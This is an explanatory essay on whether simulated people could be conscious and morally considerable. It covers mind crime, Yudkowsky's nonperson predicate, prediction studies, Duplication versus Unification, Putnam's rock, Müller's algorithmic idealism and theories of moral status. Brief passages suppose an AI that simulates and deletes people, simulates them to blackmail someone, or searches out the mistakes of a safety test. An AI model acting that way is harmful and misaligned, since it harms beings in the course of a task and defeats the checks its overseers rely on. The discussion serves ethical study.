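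People also talk about their experiences, so the model would have to predict that talk too. Yudkowsky imagines running a highly detailed model of himself and asking it whether it is conscious. It would answer that it was Eliezer Yudkowsky and seemed to have experiences, for much the same reason he would. He thinks such a model might well be a person, though not necessarily the same person as him. His argument relies on something like functionalism, so a supporter of integrated information theory would reject it.

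### Mind crime and how it could happen by accident

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discusses mind crime, in which an AI mistreats beings inside its own computations. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives the example of an AI that simulates humans to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroys them.

The book sets mind crime alongside failures that harm people outside the computer. A commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) describes one such failure, in which an AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their facial muscles. Anyone watching the AI's behaviour would notice that, but they might miss mind crime, which could go on inside a machine that was doing its job well.

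An AI might simulate people on purpose, for instance to blackmail someone who cares about them. But Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an article from an online reference work on AI safety, also describes several ways conscious beings could arise as a by-product.

An AI could most directly create simulated people by modelling real ones. An AI that is unsure what someone is like may try out many possibilities. Statisticians already use methods called particle filters, which run many simulated versions of a system and drop the ones that fit the data badly. If each version were a person, dropping one would end a life. The number of versions could far exceed the number of real people, because the AI might test thousands of guesses about each of them. Even tasks that aren't about psychology can involve modelling people. Arbital's example is reading the directions on a toaster oven, where it helps to work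 out what the writer meant.

An AI might also model other civilisations. It could simulate how intelligent life arises and develops elsewhere to estimate whether there are aliens near Earth, or to find out who built the simulation if it suspected it was in one. An AI that maps the history of the universe might do this simply because someone asks how often civilisations appear.

The AI's own parts might also be conscious. The most efficient program for a routine job such as allocating memory might be a small agent with a model of itself. If such agents were conscious, the AI would contain many of them and would end their existence whenever it replaced them. Arbital suggests that this might be less serious if they couldn't feel pleasure or pain. An AI considering an upgrade might also run models of its possible future versions, and some of those models could be conscious even if the present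 version isn't.

These routes are not equally plausible. Companies and governments have obvious reasons to want accurate predictions of people, but nobody has shown that a memory allocator works better if it can reflect on itself.

### A test that errs on one side

Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should check each model before running it, using a test that he called a nonperson predicate. The test returns 0 if a computation is definitely not a person, and 1 if it might be. If N is the test and c is any computation, there is one requirement:

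if c is a person, then N(c) = 1.

Anything that gets a 0 is therefore safe to run, at least as far as mind crime is concerned. A 1 means only "don't know", because the test may also return 1 for things that aren't people. An AI would use it as follows:

1. The AI proposes a model, without running it.
2. It applies a quick test, which Yudkowsky hopes would return 0 for the vast majority of the models an AI needs.
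3. If the quick test returns 1, the AI applies more specialised tests. A single 0 from any of them is enough, since none of them ever returns 0 for a person.
4. If every test returns 1, the AI doesn't run the model and looks for another way to make the prediction.

The requirement is one-sided because one mistake is much worse than the other. If the test returns 1 for a weather model, someone has to find another way to forecast the weather, but if it returns 0 for a person, the AI might create and delete people like that one a trillion times.

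A test that always returned 1 would meet the requirement, but it would forbid every computation. A useful test must allow powerful programs, including reasonably good models of people. Yudkowsky admitted in his post that he had no nontrivial test, and nobody has a usable one today.

Perhaps an AI could safely run any program below a certain size, since Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that a significant degree of consciousness requires significant computation. But they note that many theories of consciousness, taken literally, imply that extremely simple systems could be conscious to some degree. Even if those theories are wrong, nobody knows how much simpler than a human mind a conscious mind could be, so a cautious size limit would rule out many useful models.

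Approving programs by subject matter doesn't work either. Arbital's *Mindcrime* introduction points out that even a simulation of gravity in a solar system could, if the system were enormous, encode a computer that in turn encodes a person. This is very unlikely to happen by chance, but it becomes more likely if a capable AI is searching for the most accurate model of a person that the test allows. That model might be a disguised person, and the harder the AI searches, the more likely it is to find the test's mistakes.

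The test also can't work by running a program and asking whether it is conscious. A commenter on the Arbital article observes that any person inside would already exist by the time the test returned 1. Asking an advanced AI to design the test raises a similar problem, because the AI might simulate philosophers to predict what they would conclude about consciousness after a thousand years of thought.

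Another commenter there, Paul, thinks this worry is exaggerated. He argues that an AI needs only a crude understanding of Yudkowsky's views to realise that he would object to a full simulation of himself, and that it can ask a human about doubtful cases. Yudkowsky replies that an AI with such a crude understanding might have no idea how to apply it to a computer program. Paul's approach would probably prevent the most blatant cases, such as running a whole brain emulation to guess someone's next remark, but it doesn't offer the guarantee Yudkowsky wanted for models that are not obviously people or non-people.

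### From a city's population to a private letter

How much an AI has to compute depends on the question. Suppose it is reconstructing the history of one city and starts with the population. It needs only

Pₜ₊₁ = Pₜ + B − D + M

where P is the population, B and D are the year's births and deaths, and M is the number of people who moved in minus the number who left. A city of 1,000,000 with 11,000 births, 9,000 deaths and a net gain of 5,000 from migration will have 1,007,000 people a year later. Many of those births and moves were somebody's decision, but the calculation doesn't include anyone deciding anything.

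For an election, the AI can divide voters into groups and add up

V = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + …

where each s is a group's share of the voters and each v is the candidate's support within it. If 40% of voters are under 45 and 58% of them back her, while 46% of older voters do, she gets 50.8%. The AI can ignore individuals because their surprises mostly cancel out. If a million people voted independently, each with an even chance of choosing her, her share would typically differ from half by only about 0.05 percentage points. Real voters influence one another, which makes the error larger, but the remedy is better information about groups.

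*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) shows how well a language model trained on group statistics can predict a group's answers to questions. Imam trained the model on more than 12 million published group results from about 40 European countries, without interviews or individual records. Given a question, a group and the national result, it predicts how the group's answers differ from the nation's. On 278 questions kept out of the training data, about 4.5% of the predicted answers would have to move to another option to match the published result. The figure was 5.1% for a simpler statistical model and 5.6% for the national result alone. Imam founded the company that sells the system and hasn't released the model or its training data, so outsiders can't reproduce these numbers exactly.

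One woman's vote is harder to predict, because other people's unexpected choices don't cancel hers out. The AI would need facts about her, such as how she voted before and what she thinks about taxes, and a rule that turns them into a probability, but it would not need to follow her thoughts in the polling booth. If she was torn until the last minute, though, the facts might give a probability of only 50%, and the AI could improve on that only by working out how she weighed her reasons against each other.

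Now suppose the AI must recover a letter that she wrote to her sister and later burned. If the letter had 300 words and the AI had a 90% chance of getting each word right given the words before it, its chance of getting the whole letter right would be 0.9³⁰⁰, about 2 in 100 trillion. An even chance would require 99.8% accuracy on every word. The wording would depend on what she remembered that evening, what she wanted to hide and how she expected her sister to react. To get all of that right, a model would probably have to compute something very like her thinking. But she might have written a different letter an hour later, so even a perfect model of her could fail. A historian would probably settle for a letter that she could plausibly have written, which would be much easier to produce.

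### Prediction without simulation

Most predictions about people are more like the vote than the burned letter. The main objection to Yudkowsky's argument is that such predictions rarely require simulating anyone. In cosmology, surrogate models such as D3M already make predictions without running a simulation. Arbital concedes that an efficient AI might work with probabilities over many possible people without ever fully modeling one exact person.

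The best evidence about individuals comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), the study of 1,052 Americans mentioned earlier. Each participant talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours, then answered surveys and took part in experiments. The researchers gave a language model the person's interview, survey answers or both, minus the answers it had to predict, and told it to imitate that person. They have since revised the study using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often each method matched people's answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey.

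| Method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Giving everyone the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Language model given only demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Language model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Decision trees | 72.6% |
| Language model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people asked again two weeks later | 79.5% |

The 85% figure given earlier, which *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) still cites, comes from the study's first version. In the revised version, the best agents in the table reach about 92% of people's own consistency. Giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% on the same measure, so these agents close about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency.

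The decision trees matched the best of these agents without representing anything like a train of thought. A decision tree sorts people by applying a series of simple tests to their other answers, and nobody supposes that it has experiences. The trees did have an advantage, because they were trained on other participants' answers to the very questions they had to predict.

The agents don't seem to need much detail about a mind either. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The model often finds the answer in the transcript or infers it from a fact there. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

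People who worry about mind crime can reply that survey questions are easy, since they offer a few options and mostly concern settled opinions. The same agents did badly at economic games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed agents missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, slightly worse than the 0.28 error from predicting the average choice for everyone. People's own choices differed by 0.21 two weeks later. The agents behaved more like calculating profit-seekers than the participants did, and giving them more information about each person didn't help.

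Unfamiliar situations cause trouble too. Imam used his model to predict how public transport users would respond to a planned metro closure. Without a conventional estimate to start from, it predicted that 45% of the affected riders would change their behaviour, compared with 9.3% from a standard formula, and its answers barely depended on the length of the delay. The closure hasn't happened, so nobody can check either prediction, but the model evidently failed to capture how much real riders care about the length of a detour.

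One way to close these gaps might be to model more of the process that produces human choices. Yudkowsky warns that using abstractions wouldn't necessarily make such a model safe, since the abstract parts would still affect each other and the whole system might be sentient. A surrogate also needs examples to learn from. Records of real people can supply them for ordinary situations, but simulating people might be the easiest way to get examples of how they would have behaved in a history that never happened. Producing the training data could then harm the simulated people, even if the finished surrogate were harmless.

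The evidence so far supports the objection for populations, elections and most survey answers. It doesn't show that shortcuts will keep working as people ask for more exact predictions in more unusual circumstances, and it can't show at what point a more detailed model would become conscious.

### The actor and the character

A historian who wanted a plausible version of the burned letter could ask a language model to write it as the woman. The model would be playing a character, as language models do in the simulated societies described earlier. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes the program behind the town of 25 agents. The program retrieves entries from a character's written memory according to how recent, important and relevant they are. It also prompts the language model to draw broader conclusions from the memories and to make plans, and adds both to the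 character's memory. Without plans, a character named Klaus would eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at 1.

Park and his co-workers tested whether the characters were believable. They interviewed the characters, and 100 people ranked the answers against those from versions with parts of the memory system disabled and against answers written by people. The researchers compare the characters to animated Disney figures and say that their behaviour doesn't imply genuine agency. The later study of 1,052 people measured accuracy instead, but accuracy isn't a measure of experience either, as the decision trees show. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes simulated societies of up to a million agents, but adding characters doesn't make any one of them more likely to feel something.

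There is also a dispute over what, if anything, would have the experiences. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that a chatbot is best understood as playing a part. Their example is a game of twenty questions in which the model answers questions about an object it has supposedly chosen. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers, because it had never settled on one. In their account, the model likewise keeps open a range of characters consistent with the conversation so far, and each new line narrows the range.

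We can say that a chatbot is frightened in the way we say that Hamlet is angry, without supposing that anyone feels the emotion. This is a good reason to distrust what characters say about their feelings. But it doesn't rule out consciousness, since an actor playing Hamlet is conscious and a language model playing a character might be too.

It also leaves open whether a character could have experiences of its own. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that writing teachers tell novelists to be cruel to their characters, and suggested that this is probably all right because the simulations in our heads aren't very detailed. That defence would fail for a machine that modelled its characters in much more detail.

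Bostrom and Shulman think digital actors who are doing well themselves could permissibly play characters who suffer pain or bereavement, as human actors do. But they also consider a kind of method acting in which a digital actor builds an internal model of the character so detailed that the model suffers. The actor could remain comfortable, so we would learn nothing about the character by asking the actor how it felt.

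One sign that a character is a separate subject would be that it has lasting states of its own, which affect what it does next whether or not it has mentioned them. The object in Shanahan's game has no such states. The townspeople come closer, because a character's plan is stored in its memory before it tells anyone, and editing the plan would change its later behaviour. Yet that memory is a text file, and the same language model reads all 25 characters' files and generates their actions. A novelist could keep 25 notebooks in the same way without creating any new minds. For a character to be a separate subject, the model would have to do something for that character alone that resembled having a mind, and we can't learn from the character's notes whether it does.

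## How many observers there are in copies, reruns and recordings

Cosmologists usually run a simulation more than once. They change a setting and run it again, or keep the settings and generate new density variations for the early universe. After a crash, they restart from a backup. If a simulated woman suffered in the first run, it would matter whether a rerun created more suffering or only repeated a calculation.

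Suppose two brains are identical down to the last atom and are in the same conscious state. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, describes two possible answers to how many streams of experience there are. According to Duplication, there are two, which feel exactly alike. According to Unification, there is only one, which both brains support. The same question arises when two computers run the same mind in the same virtual world. Whether there would be two people is a separate question, since one person might conceivably have two identical experiences at once.

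Bostrom defends Duplication mainly by showing what Unification would imply. Under Unification, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so nobody could object to the copying on those grounds. Torturing someone would also add no pain if the victim's resulting brain state already existed elsewhere. It may well exist elsewhere, because the universe is quite likely infinite, and random processes in an infinite universe would produce every possible human brain state somewhere. In that case, we could never cause any pain or pleasure.

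Unification would also undermine science. The radiation left over from the early universe is about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers will measure 3.1 by chance, but we can normally disregard them because far more observers get the right reading. If identical experiences merge, each possible experience of reading either number exists once, so correct readings are no longer more common.

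A third argument is that your experience would depend on events in distant galaxies. Your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state no other brain had ever been in, and stop at 10:34.

The first argument is weaker than it looks, because a view can be awkward for ethics and still be true. Bostrom suggests that the ethical consequences are part of what the question means. This is a good answer to people who think the question is only about words, but not to people who think the consequences are merely unwelcome. The third argument doesn't have this weakness. Bostrom found only one published defender of Unification, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff.

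### Splitting a computer down the middle

If two computers contain two streams of experience, a computer that gradually becomes two must gain a stream at some point. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wire, running a mind and its virtual world, and splits it in four steps:

1. Current flows along the wires as usual.
2. Someone imagines a plane running lengthwise through the middle of every wire. No current happens to cross it.
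3. Someone slides a thin insulating sheet into the plane.
4. Someone moves the two halves far apart.

Imagining a plane changes nothing, and the halves are already working independently by step 4, so the second stream must appear at step 3, when the sheet is added. Before that step, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would have gone around through the lower half. The sheet made that impossible. Since no current was crossing between the halves anyway, the sheet changed only what would have happened if something had gone wrong.

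The insulation could also be added one component at a time. At first, each operation would happen twice and the results would immediately rejoin. A single operation is far too simple to support an experience, so there would still be one stream. As the stretches of separate computation grew longer, some would be long enough to support a piece of experience, and that piece would occur twice.

Bostrom considers a computer whose basic switches are inherently random, each giving the right output only 99% of the time. A run of 10,000 operations would be entirely correct about twice in 10⁴⁴ attempts. In such a run, the machine would pass through exactly the same states as a reliable one. A machine with perfect switches would certainly be running the program, while one with purely random switches would only be mimicking it by coincidence. Bostrom sees no plausible point between these extremes at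 which the conscious experience would suddenly vanish. It can't vanish piece by piece either, because every part of the run is equally unreliable.

He concludes that the quantity of experience can fall smoothly, so that a machine might contain 0.85 of a stream of experience. A pain in that machine would feel just as bad, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two do. Two computers with leaky insulation between them might contain 1.78 streams. One could instead say that there is no fact about how many streams such machines contain.

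This also gives critics a new reply to the thought experiment about Joe, the man whose neurons a surgeon is replacing with chips. If the quantity of his experience decreased, he would still see bright red and would not be wrong about anything.

### A thousand runs of one painful life

Someone who accepts Duplication can still doubt that the value of identical lives adds up. The physicist Adrian Kent explores that doubt in *Replication Ethics* (2019). In his example, Alice and several others are 21 years old and dying, and there is just enough time to scan their brains. The makers can give *N* different people one good simulated life each, or run Alice's life *N* times. No run affects any other or the outside world. Scanning one brain takes fewer resources than scanning many, so if each run is worth the same, the makers should copy Alice.

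A universe with a billion identical Alices seems to Kent less worth creating than one with a billion different people. It also seems unfair to give Alice every life and the others none. He would be glad of an extra year of simulated life, but hardly more grateful to learn that other computers would replay that same year. He calls the view that repeats add less value "replication inferiority", and the view that they add none "replication futility". He doesn't settle on either, but he argues that it makes no difference whether the runs happen at the same time or one after another, so a rerun next year counts the same as a run on a second computer today.

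As a worked example, suppose a woman's life lasts 50 years, all of them painful, and is run 1,000 times identically, then 1,000 more times with a glitch in each run. In each glitch, adapted from one of Kent's examples, a speck in her field of vision is a slightly different shade for ten seconds. Each glitch comes at a different moment and has no later effects. The table gives the years of pain on each view, except that for Kent's two views it gives the number of years that would be equally bad. The 1% is only an illustration.

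| View | 1,000 identical runs | 1,000 runs with glitches |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | 50,000 years | 50,000 years |
| Unification, comparing whole lives | 50 years | 50,000 years |
| Unification, comparing moments | 50 years | 50 years and 3 hours |
| Replication inferiority, if each run counts 1% less than the last | 5,000 years | slightly over 5,000 years |
| Replication futility | 50 years | slightly over 50 years |

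If we compare whole lives, a speck of colour adds 49,950 years of pain, which is absurd. A defender of Unification should compare moments instead, as Bostrom does when he imagines a brain's experience switching on and off. Kent reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that a tiny change in a life can't greatly change its value, so nearly identical lives should count almost as if they were identical.

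The views differ less if a variation has lasting effects. Suppose the 1,000 lives diverge for good after 20 years. Comparing moments then gives 20 shared years plus 30 separate years for each run, or 30,020 years in all. Scientists usually rerun a simulation to see what changes, so for many reruns Unification would offer little comfort. It matters most for exact repeats, such as restarting from a backup.

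Kent's examples are good lives, and his intuitions are less convincing for bad ones. Variety is a reason to prefer a billion different people to a billion Alices. But someone who has put Alice through 50 years of pain can hardly excuse doing it again by saying that the second run contains nothing new. Kent also warns against using the idea to rank existing people, and suggests treating any two human lives today as completely different.

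### Redundancy, recordings and other hard cases

Some computers do every calculation twice to catch errors. In *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class*, the cosmologists Schneider and Olum (2013) point out that Duplication seems to put two observers in such a machine. Many electrons carry every signal in a computer, so any computer is redundant in a sense.

Bostrom's split-wire example suggests that the number of streams of experience depends on how long duplicate computations run separately. If a machine compares and merges its results after every operation, the duplicated stretches are too short to support experience, so there is only one stream. There are two if two processors work separately for an hour before comparing results. The electrons in a wire don't count separately because nothing insulates them from each other. On this view, makers could double the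 number of sufferers just by changing how often a machine compares results, which is an uncomfortable implication.

Unification implies that both machines produce a single stream of experience, but Schneider and Olum argue that it has trouble with small differences. They see no good reason to say that a new observer appears when one of 100 identical simulations comes to differ from the rest by a single atom. A defender can reply that only differences in experience count, but would then have to say how small such a difference can be and still count.

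Recordings raise a different problem. Schneider and Olum imagine a second computer that goes through all the same states as the first by copying them, without calculating anything. If going through those states is enough for an observer, it shouldn't matter if the states spend a year on tape before the second computer reads them. It also shouldn't matter if the computer only moves a pointer along the tape. But then it is hard to see why the tape isn't an observer while it sits on the shelf.

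The natural reply is that in a recording no state causes the next. To challenge this, Schneider and Olum describe a machine that both copies each state and computes it. In one version the computed result overwrites the identical copy, and in the other the copy overwrites the computed result. They doubt that the order matters. But the two versions respond differently to interference, which was the test Kanai and Ma used. If someone altered a simulated neuron, the change would carry forward in the first version, but the next copy would erase it in the second. So the versions do differ, even though the memory holds the same numbers at every step of an undisturbed run.

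A lookup table stores a reply to everything anyone might say to it. A table that covered every sequence of 100 yes-or-no questions would need 2¹⁰⁰ rows, more than 10³⁰. Unlike a recording, it would still give the right replies if the questions were different. But it has no parts that do the work of neurons, so it fails Chalmers's standard of having the same organisation as a brain. The obvious way to fill in the table is to run the observer through every possible conversation, and any suffering would then be over before anyone used the table.

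Encryption hides an observer but does not obviously remove her. Some methods let a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Suppose a simulated woman's life runs in this form and the makers then destroy the only key. Nobody could read her states or talk to her again. Yet the machine does exactly what it did while the key existed, so it would be strange if deleting a file in another building ended her experience. It is less clear whether encrypted data has the right structure for experience at all. The key is short and the makers fixed it before the run, so it doesn't supply the details of her life when it is used to interpret the data. That is a reason to think the structure is there, and if it is, both Duplication and Unification count one stream.

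Slowing a run down a millionfold doesn't change the number of streams either. An hour of the woman's pain would take 114 years, but she would feel one hour. If clock time determined how bad a life was, makers could make any life a million times less bad by running it on a computer a million times faster. That seems wrong, but the question isn't settled. Mogensen takes it seriously in *Welfare and felt duration*, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists it as open.

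### Whether a rock already runs every program

All these cases assume that a computer running a mind does something a rock doesn't. Putnam's objection about the rock is against this assumption. According to Shagrir's *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, meaning any system with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor.

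A rock can be counted as running a program if its states are labelled the right way. Suppose the program's state runs 1, 0, 1, 0. The rock changes slightly from moment to moment, so call its first four states *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. If "1" means "*a* or *c*" and "0" means "*b* or *d*", the rock has run 1, 0, 1, 0. With enough labels, it could be counted as running the simulated woman's whole life.

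Putnam and Searle were trying to show that running a program can't be what gives something a mind, not that rocks have minds. But a functionalist who accepted their argument could conclude that every possible observer already exists in every rock, so starting a simulation is permissible because it adds no observers. The same reasoning would excuse hitting a neighbour, because the neighbour's pain would already exist in the rocks.

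Chalmers argued in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that implementing a given computation places a very strong constraint on a physical system. The system must have the right causal structure, so it would also have to behave correctly in situations that never arise. A network of 50 on/off units has about 10¹⁵ possible states, and a system that implements it must be able to move correctly from every one of them. Labeling a rock's states as steps in a computation covers only the one sequence that the rock went through.

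The labels alone also determine which program is supposedly being run. A post on the forum GreaterWrong, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, points out that the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on could "implement" any program in the same way, with each number standing for one step. Schneider and Olum reach the same conclusion from their tape. Since each state follows from the previous one by a fixed rule, the tape could hold only the step numbers and leave the reader to work out the states. They call this absurd but aren't sure where the argument goes wrong. One plausible answer is that whoever works out the states is running the program.

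In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker claim against Chalmers, that over a limited time every open system goes through the sequence of states that a program produces in one particular run. An hour of the woman's life is one such sequence. If experience depends only on what actually happens in that hour, Chalmers can't appeal to what the machine would have done otherwise. But Bostrom's insulating sheet and the exclusion of recordings both depend on such appeals. Anyone who gives them up loses the simplest explanation of why a computer might contain an observer when a tape or a rock does not.

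Chalmers's standard may also be too permissive. Shagrir discusses the possibility that one physical system implements several automata at once, each complex enough for a mind. If so, someone could build a machine that meets every requirement in Chalmers's theory and still not know how many observers it contains.

### Dust, and a world that makers only share

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), Paul Durham runs a simulated copy of himself that counts aloud while the computer calculates the moments of its life out of order and in different places. The copy notices no difference. Durham concludes that a mind doesn't need a machine to connect its moments, which could be scattered through space and time like dust and still form the same mind. On this hypothesis, a simulated world continues after its makers switch off the computer, because the rest of its history exists elsewhere in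 the dust.

Durham's experiment has a gap. Computing the tenth second of a life normally requires the ninth, so somebody has to work through the states in order before anyone can shuffle them. The shuffled version would then be a recording. The dust hypothesis also implies too much. If every sequence of moments exists somewhere, your present moment has countless continuations in which the room dissolves into noise. Schneider and Olum raise the same problem for minds made of pure mathematics, arguing that if every possible future exists exactly once, it makes no sense to call one more likely than another.

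The physicist Markus Müller tries to supply the missing probabilities with a theory that *Algorithmic idealism* (Müller 2025) sets out for general readers. It begins with "self states", patterns that contain everything about a being at one moment, including its memories. A brain represents a self state roughly as five fingers represent the number five, but the state is not located in any brain or computer. In the theory, what happens to you next depends only on your present self state, and simple continuations are more likely than complicated ones.

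In the simplest mathematical version, a self state is a string of 0s and 1s, *x*, which grows by one digit at a time. Feed random coin flips into a universal computer as its program, and let M(*x*) be the probability that its output begins with *x*. The chance that the next digit is 1 is then

P(1 | *x*) = M(*x*1) / (M(*x*0) + M(*x*1))

where *x*0 and *x*1 are the string with the new digit added. Strings that a short program can produce have a high M. After a long run of 1s, another 1 is almost certain, because "keep printing 1" is a very short program. In the same way, someone who remembers an orderly world should expect the order to continue. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, explain that such a being will, with some probability, find its experiences matching those of a body in a simple world with stable laws.

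On this view, the simulated woman's self states exist as numbers do, so her makers don't create her, and she would have the same experiences if nobody had built the computer. Starting the simulation only lets them share a world with her. Müller concludes that shutting down an isolated simulation doesn't kill its inhabitants. He compares such a simulation to a movie rather than a zoo, since destroying a film does nothing to the people in it. Deleting one copy among many would be equally harmless.

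Müller imagines a maker who interferes with a simulation by placing a giant pink rabbit, dressed in a spacesuit, beside the house of a simulated being called Charlie. A world with an unexplained rabbit is more complicated than one without, so Charlie will probably continue in the world where no rabbit appears. The being on the screen, who stares at the rabbit and remembers Charlie's past, is someone else and is just as conscious. By the same logic, a maker who cured Charlie of an illness by an unexplained miracle would probably be helping someone else, while Charlie stayed ill.

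In his joint paper with Müller, the philosopher Kelvin McQueen objects that it is unclear what these probabilities are probabilities of. If a self jumps from one state to the next, every jump may leave an unconscious shell behind, and you could be talking to one now. If there is no self apart from the states, nothing makes one state the continuation of another, because they have no positions in space or time. Müller replies that whether a state is conscious depends on the state itself, not on whether a self has jumped into it, so all copies of a conscious person are equally conscious. He takes "what will happen to me next?" as a basic question and uses the theory to answer it without defining "me". He compares this to how physicists successfully use quantum probabilities while still disputing what they mean.

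Even if the theory is coherent, the evidence for it is thin. In the 2026 revision of *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), Sienicki points out that the theory's strongest results apply only to its simple version, in which nobody forgets anything. He adds that a rule about which experiences come next doesn't cover rights or welfare, so it can't show that ending a simulation is harmless.

The theory preserves much of everyday morality. If you hug a friend who shares your world, the friend will almost certainly feel it. But Müller applies the same account to birth as to simulation, so on his account parents don't create a new conscious being either. If that made it harmless to start a simulation full of agony, it would also be harmless to conceive a child knowing its whole life would be agony. Hardly anyone would accept that, and the theory gives no reason to treat the simulated woman differently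 from the child.

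## What would give a simulated observer moral status

In *The Interests of Digital Minds* (2018), Bostrom illustrates moral status by contrasting a little pyramid of pebbles with a dog. Kicking over the pyramid may wrong the person who built it but can't wrong the pyramid, whereas kicking the dog wrongs the dog, even if its owner gave permission.

The contrast doesn't tell us where the dog's status comes from, because the dog differs from the pebbles in so many ways. It can suffer, it sees and hears, it wants things, and it may have lived with a family for years. A simulation could separate these features. A simulated observer might have experiences that never feel good or bad, or might pursue plans without experiencing anything. There are four main candidates for the source of moral status:

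- Sentience: a being has moral status if and only if it can have experiences that feel good or bad.
- Consciousness: a being has moral status if and only if it can have experiences of any kind.
- Desires or agency: a being can have moral status because it wants things, or because it can set goals and pursue them, even if it has no experiences.
- Social relations: a being's moral status comes from how others respond to it and take responsibility for it, not from any feature of the being itself.

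Shepherd writes in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies* that many people think a being must be capable of good or bad feelings to have moral status, some think it must be conscious but need not have such feelings, and few think it could have moral status without any consciousness.

### Five zombies and one human

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote in the 18th century that the important question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that if a being can neither suffer nor enjoy anything, there is nothing to take into account. He called sentience "the only defensible boundary of concern for the interests of others".

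Chalmers draws the boundary at consciousness instead. In *Reality+* (2022), he describes the zombie trolley problem. You are driving a runaway trolley that will kill one conscious human on the track ahead. You can switch to another track, where it will kill five philosophical zombies, which are almost exactly like humans but have no experiences at all. (The simulated woman would be a kind of zombie if she behaved just like the original but felt nothing.)

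When Chalmers put the problem to people in informal polls, most said you should switch tracks and kill the zombies. A small minority said zombies count for as much as humans, so you should let the trolley kill the human.

The majority could give this answer and still think that zombies matter. If the importance of lives adds up, they need only think that each zombie matters less than a fifth as much as a human. Chalmers therefore describes a more extreme choice, between killing one conscious chicken and killing a planet of zombies. If the planet has eight billion zombies, it makes sense to save the chicken only if each zombie matters less than an eight-billionth as much as the chicken. People's answers are less clear here, and Chalmers says his own intuition wavers. So the polls support the claim that consciousness makes a being matter more, but give much weaker support to the claim that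 beings without it don't matter at all.

Chalmers accepts the stronger claim for a different reason. He thinks all value depends on consciousness. If a being can't have experiences, nothing can be good or bad from its perspective, and it is natural to conclude that the being has no moral status.

Bentham and Singer could agree with this, because zombies lack pleasure and pain along with every other experience. To decide whether moral status requires sentience or only consciousness, we need to consider a being that has experiences but no good or bad feelings.

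### The philosophical Vulcan

Chalmers's philosophical Vulcan, named after Mr Spock's people in *Star Trek*, is conscious but never feels pleasure, pain, happiness or any other good or bad emotion. She sees, hears and thinks about complicated subjects. She may want to advance science, help her neighbours or raise a family, although she takes no pleasure in succeeding. We have some idea of what this is like, since we can look at a building or think about a meeting without feeling anything about it.

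If sentience is necessary for moral status, a conscious observer without feelings has none. Chalmers calls such beings Vulcans, and he thinks it would obviously be unacceptable to kill a whole planet of them to save one human with ordinary feelings. He also thinks it would be monstrous to kill one Vulcan to save an hour on the way to work. In his view, a Vulcan matters about as much as a human. Feelings make a big difference to how well a life goes, but a person doesn't need them to matter.

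The commuting case would support only the weaker conclusion that a Vulcan's life is worth more than an hour of someone's time, and many people would say the same of a dog's life.

Someone who defends sentience can also say that we judge these cases badly because we can't really imagine them. Chalmers knows of no human who has neither good nor bad feelings, and people who try to picture such a being may picture Spock, who has some. They may also be thinking of the Vulcan's wish to stay alive, which her killer would frustrate. Chalmers responds by imagining a Vulcan who doesn't care whether she lives or dies, and he still finds it monstrous to kill her. But this judgement is less secure, because it is harder to say what the killer takes from her if nothing ever feels good to her and she doesn't mind dying. Chalmers would say the killer takes a rich conscious life, but the dispute is about whether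 such a life has value without feelings.

*Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020), a blog post, distinguishes whether anything in a Vulcan's life is good or bad for her from whether she matters. Perhaps nothing in her life is good for her as it stands, but that may itself be a misfortune, and we would have strong moral reasons to give her feelings if we could. A defender of sentience could therefore answer that killing her is wrong because she would lose the chance of a life she could enjoy. But the makers of a simulation might be able to add feelings to almost any simulated mind, and perhaps to programs that have no experiences yet. If the mere possibility of adding feelings were enough for moral status, far too many programs would have it.

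Defenders of sentience can also challenge Chalmers's reason for excluding zombies, which is that nothing is good or bad for them. If things are good or bad for someone because of how they feel, then nothing is good or bad for a Vulcan either. If things can be good for a Vulcan because she wants them, it isn't obvious why a zombie's identical goals would count for nothing. Chalmers has to say that experience makes the difference even without feelings. That is plausible for someone who understands proofs and watches sunsets, but less so for a being whose only experience is an unchanging patch of grey. He does allow that a being with minimal consciousness might have only minimal moral status.

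### Goals without experience

Both sides in this argument assume that a being with no experiences has no moral status. Bradley and Saad (2025) question that assumption in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*. They imagine a future AI called Antony that can match people at almost every mental task. Even if Antony has no experiences, they argue, he might matter because he has desires, acts as an agent, or has abilities he could develop. He might also have access consciousness, meaning that information in his mind is available to guide his thoughts and actions directly, whether or not he experiences it.

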